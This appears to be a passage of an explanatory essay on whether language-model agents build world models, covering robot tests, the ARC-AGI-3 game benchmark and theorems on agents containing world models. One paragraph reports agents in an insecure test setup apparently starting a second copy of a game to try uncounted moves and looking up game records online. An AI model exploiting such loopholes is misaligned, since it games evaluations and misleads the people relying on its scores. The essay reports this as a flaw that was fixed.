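Astra has also made progress on real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on two-armed robots. Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts, so it can handle some cloth despite its trouble with the simulated laundry. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an evaluation company ranks language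 models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

These results refute the claim that systems that began as text predictors cannot handle the physical world, but they do not show how much of the ability came from text. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, notes that such models now handle other kinds of data too. The robot tests also used finished models that had been through reinforcement learning, and gave them a harness and practice. LeCun's narrower argument, that text alone contains too little information about the physical world, therefore remains open. Giving the same robot tasks to a base model trained only on text would test it more directly.

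Performance also depends on the control interface. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from July, tested models with several ways of controlling the same robots. When models had to choose every movement of a robot arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. No model could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. Models did much better when they gave instructions to a separate network already trained to control the robot's movements. On the arm, the combination usually did worse than that network alone, although the strongest models helped with tasks the network could not do by itself.

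Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands per second, while the models could issue fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models responded. A language model can avoid this problem by writing a program that controls the robot. Several models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds this way.

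Berman and colleagues also found that much of the improvement between generations of models came after the first attempt. When balancing a pendulum and playing a pinball-like game invented by the researchers, older and newer models mostly did about equally well at first, but newer ones improved more after seeing the results. The models in Artificial Analysis's test also had to learn from practice, and they used notes and code to keep what they learned for later episodes. This gives them some of the lasting learning that Sutton finds missing in language models, although their weights stay the same.

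## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Nobody tells the player the goal, the rules or what the controls do, whereas a robot task comes with a stated goal, such as putting dishes in a rack. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test how well the player explores, forms a model of the game, works out what to aim for, and plans.

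The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a game called ls20. In level 1, the player has to change the shape of a key until it opens the exit. Level 2 adds pellets that restore the player's supply of moves, and in level 3 the key must also have the right colour.

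ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and made them easier than the rest. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

### Counting actions

The score for a level depends on the number of actions a model takes to complete it, a, and a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first three at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that completes all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Reasoning and running code do not count as actions, so the score measures how much experience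 of a game a model needs.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's result, which could depend on a lucky early choice.

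The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. In its data for the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. People who gave up before a level also don't count toward its baseline. An average person would therefore score well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates that score at 48% on the public games.

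### From less than 1% to 100%

The scores at launch come from the foundation's paper, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
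| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms that Opus 5 held the record on July 24. The foundation had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort.

Part of the later rise in scores came from a change in the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of a game grew long enough, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the model's score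 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder, semi-private games. The article also quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, who accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark.

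The foundation now reports each model's results with two harnesses when it can. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. Memory therefore made a large difference, but the models also improved, since even Astra's lower score is about eight times GPT-5.6's official 7.78%.

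### Knowing what a key does without knowing the game

In the spring, the foundation went through 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures:

- *The model learned what an action did but not how to use it.* In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container first and then pour to reproduce a pattern. This was the most common failure.
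- *The model mistook the game for one it knew.* GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key, as the arcade game Breakout. Both models wasted actions testing rules from games such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban.
- *The model completed a level for the wrong reason.* Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets.

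The first failure involves a partial transition model. Opus 4.7 could have predicted the result of either key by itself, but it did not combine the two predictions into a plan. The second failure comes from learning from records. The models' knowledge of existing games led them to make wrong predictions about a new one.

The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea without committing to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored but went on considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 comes from separate runs in which it was asked to explain itself, because it returned no reasoning in the normal test.

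### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra wrote down its plans and the state of a game in its own compact notation. In the game s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. It also recorded which cell controlled which mechanism, or the player's position, direction and load on a given turn. Astra therefore had a record of what each action does, in a form it could combine into a plan, which Opus 4.7 lacked in cd82.

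The foundation had seen similar notes from other models and found Astra's more precise. It did not test the effect of altering or removing them, the kind of test researchers ran on Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The notes are evidence of a model of the game, but they don't show how much of Astra's success depended on this notation.

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the foundation expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they could finish the games. It now observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt.

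### Writing a program that predicts the game

Researchers at NVIDIA told a language model to build its model of the game as a program. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents*, describe an agent that could run Python code, store memories and follow about 50 lines of instructions. The instructions had four parts:

1. *Encode.* Write a function that reduces the grid to the few facts that matter, z = encode(grid).
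2. *Predict.* Write a function that gives the next state for any action, z′ = predict(z, action).
3. *Check.* After each turn, compare the prediction with what happened, and correct the program if they differ.
4. *Search.* Once the program is reliable, use it to look for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Suppose only the player's row and column matter in a maze. The program predicts that pressing "right" at (3, 5) leads to (3, 6), but in the game the player stays at (3, 5), so the agent adds a wall to the program. With four possible moves, there are about a million ten-move sequences, and the agent can try all of them in the program without taking any actions in the game.

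This design closely resembles LeCun's JEPA, except that a language model wrote the encoder and the predictor as Python functions during the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in this setup, compared with 13.3% in the foundation's own test. But the agent also had code, long-term memory and a different budget, and Furgale and colleagues call the comparison only indicative. Their runs with the older GPT-5.5 separate the causes better. The full setup scored 50.2%. With the same memory system but instructions to test hypotheses instead of building an executable world model, the score fell by 8.5 points to 41.7%. With the world-model instructions but plain text files in place of the memory system, it fell by 11.8 points to 38.4%.

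Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the company SingularityNET, had tried a similar idea earlier. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 58.1% on the public games when it had to write a Python model of each game, test it against past observations, simplify it and plan with it. A second study, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, added these requirements one at a time. With GPT-5.5 at its higher setting for reasoning effort, the scores were:

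| What the agent had to maintain | Score |
|---|---|
| A description of the game in words | 72.5% |
| The same, plus an executable model | 69.7% |
| The same, with regular simplification | 73.1% |
| The same, with checks against every recorded observation | 74.8% |

These differences are small, given that each game was run only once. In one run with checks, the agent scored 4.8% on r11l, the game that all ten people finished. Changing the language model mattered much more. At the same effort, GPT-5.5 scored 24 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 across the four versions.

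The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.8% with all the requirements and 96.0% with only a description in words, and it completed every level of the public games both ways. The version with only a description took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with all the requirements, including checks, took 55% fewer but used more than three times as much computing. Rodionov's results show that a strong model can play well without being required to keep a permanent simulator. They do not show that it can do without code, because even the version without an executable model could write short programs at any time.

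GPT-5.6 Sol has scored from 13.3% to 98.8% on the same 25 games. Competence depends on the model and harness together, and a low score in a bare harness can reflect only a small part of what the model can do. The limits also differed. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level, while Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level and let some games run for more than a day.

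### Having a world model and building one

A game invented for a test has no records for a model to learn from. If the game is really new, pretraining cannot have put a transition model of it into the weights, and a probe of the weights before play would not find one. The model needs a method for finding out how a game works. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on recordings of experiments applied such a method to five variables. Today's best models do this for games with several interacting rules, and they write down what they find.

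Asking whether a language model contains a world model is therefore too narrow here, because a system can start without a transition model and build one outside its weights, in notes or code. Such a model also has practical advantages over one inside a network. A person can read it, the agent can correct one rule without disturbing the rest, and ordinary search can use it. But a model can fit every past observation and still predict wrongly. For example, a program without walls will fit the data if the player in the maze has never run into one.

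Sutton objects that a language model does not learn from surprise. In these games, an agent that is surprised revises its notes or program and keeps the revision for the rest of the game. At least in Rodionov's experiments, the revision does not carry over to the next game, because the agent starts each game with an empty workspace. A person who had played 20 such games would probably be better at the next one.

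Agents with a reason to look ahead may also find a simulator. Qian and colleagues found that agents seldom used a perfect simulator when they had one. But in an early, insecure version of Rodionov's setup, an agent running GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that would not count. Another agent appears to have looked up a public record of the game online. Rodionov closed both loopholes and discarded the affected results.

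### Do high scores mean general competence?

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) argues that simple tricks can win all 25 public games, which would make the games poor evidence of competence. It reports that a single action chosen blindly can win ten of them, and repeating one action 50 to 200 times can win eight.

These claims are weak. Liew found that selecting a cell without giving its coordinates caused a software error, which the game library counted as a win in 18 of the games. In his own test, an agent taking 200 random actions per game won none, which is hard to explain if one ordinary key press could win ten. The claims also conflict with the foundation's checks, which required that a million random steps beat no level after the first.

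Exhaustive search is a more serious shortcut. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model and no training. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and heads for the nearest untried action. On six preview games from 2025, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels. A language model that wrote code did slightly worse than random play on the three games where the two could be compared. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence of understanding. The number of actions is better evidence, because a search that takes 5,000 actions on a level people finish in 50 scores 0.01%.

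Scores on the public games are less reliable for other reasons. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human games. A harness can also suit some games and not others. Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that researchers had designed around three public games, scored 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, and zero on bp35. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prize-winning entrant in the foundation's competition also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on hidden ones. The results of Furgale and colleagues and of both of Rodionov's studies come only from public games, and GPT-5.6 appeared after those games were released. The scores near 100% for GPT-6 and its rivals are more reliable because they come from games the foundation has not published.

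*ARC-AGI-3* warns that even if the test games are unpublished, a developer could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier benchmarks of static grid puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

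Little is public about the training behind the rise. OpenAI disclosed in July that it trains its models to reason privately, keep that reasoning in the conversation and continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long, all of which should help in a long game. OpenAI did not say whether its models had practised on games like these, and the foundation did not address this in its reports on Opus 5 and Astra. Neither organisation separated the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, so the scores cannot settle the dispute over what each contributes.

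A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would still have to work out each private game for itself, but it would have learned how to do so by acting in the practice games. Its score would partly reflect the success of learning by control, and would be weaker evidence of how the model would handle other kinds of unfamiliar tasks.

Many smaller models score low on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that skill at puzzles does not automatically bring skill at unfamiliar games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. But on ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. The low scores are further evidence that trivial tricks do not win the games.

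The games are also simpler than most real tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, and it does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Astra made few discoveries in Yang and colleagues' simulated room, where it received no signal when it had found a hidden law. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the player can tell that it has done something right when it completes a level, and the next level tests whether it knows what that was.

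## A proof that general agents contain world models

An agent can win an unfamiliar game by building a model of it, but this does not show that competence always requires a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps looking at its surroundings doesn't need an internal copy of them. Self-driving road vehicles of the 1980s gave his view some support. Engineers first programmed them to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path through it, but the models were often badly wrong. Two teams then had their vehicles find the road in the camera image and steer to stay on it instead, which worked.

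Research on automatic control had already produced the opposite claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) defined a good regulator as one that makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator chooses at random, in some state of the system, between two responses with different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring one response, so it is not the best regulator. The best regulator can therefore follow a fixed rule, r = h(s), that gives one response r for each state s. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows this kind of rule a model of the system.

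This is a weak sense of "model". Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally good regulators follow no such rule, though they consider these needlessly complex. More seriously, the rule may give the same response in every state. For example, a bolt that keeps a door shut whether or not the wind is blowing regulates the door perfectly, so this definition counts the bolt as a model of the weather.

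*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator. Whenever an agent keeps a system within chosen limits, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the bolt as believing that the weather might be anything.

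### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result by requiring an agent to succeed at many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P of reaching state s′ after action a in state s never changes. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

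The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal of depth n or less, an agent's chance of success be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

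The theorem states that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 at a depth of 10 and 0.07 at a depth of 100. Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it maintains that rate up to a depth of about 900, it must encode the same probability to within 0.07.

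Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the maximum error at a depth of 100 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, or nearly five times P. A highly competent agent's world model may therefore contain no information about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Planning uses a model and a goal to work out what to do. The proof works in another direction, using the goal and what the agent does to work out the model. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over a certain door sill in 70% of attempts. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

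- beep, then make ten attempts and get over the sill at most k times; or
- flash a light, then make ten attempts and get over it more than k times.

The robot has to commit itself with its first action, which amounts to a bet on how often it will succeed. The observer repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
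|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

The best possible robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7, from which the observer can infer that the probability is near 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because a wrong bet at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by far more than 10%. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts give a more precise estimate, so the error shrinks as goals get deeper. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

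The observer needs only the agent's first action, so unlike the probes that researchers used on Othello-GPT, the method works on a system whose internals are secret. The method also recovers a transition model, the stronger kind of world model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random actions. With goals based on up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the shortest records to 0.034 for those with the longest. The method worked well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. But each agent planned with an explicit built-in model. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, not that an agent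 designed without a model will develop one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent need not contain such a model if all its goals concern only the next state. Suppose the goal is to light a lamp at the next step, and an agent presses the left switch instead of the right one. This choice shows only that the left switch is at least as likely to work. The probabilities could be 90% for the left switch and 80% for the right, or 9% and 8%.

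The proof also shows that any actions the agent prefers would be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effect. The probabilities in that environment could be anything, so the agent's choices don't limit them.

The road vehicles were a similar case. They had one goal and could meet it by correcting their position from moment to moment. Their success is therefore compatible with the theorem, which applies to agents that can pursue, on request, many goals that take many steps.

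### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent can choose at random, δ has to be below ½. An agent that tossed a coin before every bet would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

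The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to true states, even if the agent cannot tell which state it is in. After its first action, the agent can meet the goals as well as any other by moving at random for as long as necessary, and may not know when it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. For example, those probabilities would not affect its choices in a world where every state looks the same.

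Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The question about ten attempts at the sill covers 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, while each simpler goal offers only two, such as three successes in a row or one failure. If a perfect agent prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, then P³ ≥ 1 − P and P⁴ ≤ 1 − P, so P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

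*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with one to do well on average. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then allows an error that depends on the agent's average shortfall, however long the goals are. The paper also covers agents that see only part of their environment. If two histories call for clearly different bets, such an agent's memory must usually distinguish them, even if its present view is the same in both. For instance, a robot that has seen someone lock a door has to remember this if the locked door looks like an unlocked one.

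None of this extends to counterfactual questions. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets over the sill 70% of the time whether it approaches fast or slowly. Even exact transition probabilities do not determine whether a failed fast attempt would have succeeded at low speed, and Nayebi proves this in general terms. Nayebi also stresses that competence can require an agent to make a distinction only if the goals test it.

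### Changed conditions

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the environment itself. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

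According to the theorem in that paper, an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. The proof again relies on finding the points where the agent's decision switches, this time as the mixture of changes varies. The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying a patient. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other decisions.

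Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed conditions than to pursue new goals under the old ones. Suppose a disease produces a fever and a rash on the same day. A transition model can predict both without specifying whether the fever causes the rash. An agent could use it to choose well among the existing treatments, but not to predict what would happen to the rash if a new drug blocked only the fever.

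### What the theorem does not establish

"Contain" has a weak meaning in the theorem. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, because an observer could recover the transition probabilities by asking it enough questions. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and finding each switching point among 50 values of k takes about six questions, so about 12,000 questions would be enough. But nothing in the table computes a next state or compares plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

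Brooks could therefore be right that an intelligent robot needs no explicit map. But under the theorem's assumptions, a general agent must still learn how its environment works, and that information must be somewhere in its policy.

The theorem also does not imply that a good predictor will be competent. It shows that competence requires a model, but an agent needs a way of choosing actions as well. The taxi network trained on random walks had a good map but took routes several times longer than necessary. For the same reason, an observer may fail to recover a model from an agent that has one but plans badly.

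Nobody has shown that a language model meets the premises. Most real-world tasks have no manageable list of states, and many involve steps that can't be undone. Even Sokoban breaks the rule that every state is reachable from every other, because some pushes are irreversible. The agent must also succeed at a specified family of goals, including odd ones like getting over a sill at most six times in ten. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows success at the goals its designers chose, not at the family of goals the proof requires.

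### Why neither training route gains

The theorem does not depend on how the agent learned, so both sides can cite it. Someone who agrees with Sutskever can say that competence requires a world model and that predicting text supplies one. A supporter of Sutton can agree that competence requires a world model but say that it has to come from an agent's own experience.

Richens and colleagues argue that since general agents must learn a model anyway, there is less reason to prefer methods that avoid building one explicitly. But whether to build an explicit model is a separate choice from whether to start with prediction or control. Dreamer 3 built an explicit model while learning by control from the start, and V-JEPA 2 built one from recordings. An explicit model may also be harder to learn than a policy that contains the same information, and the theorem does not cover that comparison.

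It does imply that either kind of training has to provide enough information about what actions do. Records may not provide it if a hidden cause influenced the recorded actions. Richens and Everitt note that an agent trained on rewards also cannot learn a causal model if its training data fit several. This can happen even when all the data come from the agent's own experience, if it has never tried an action or has tried it only under one set of conditions.
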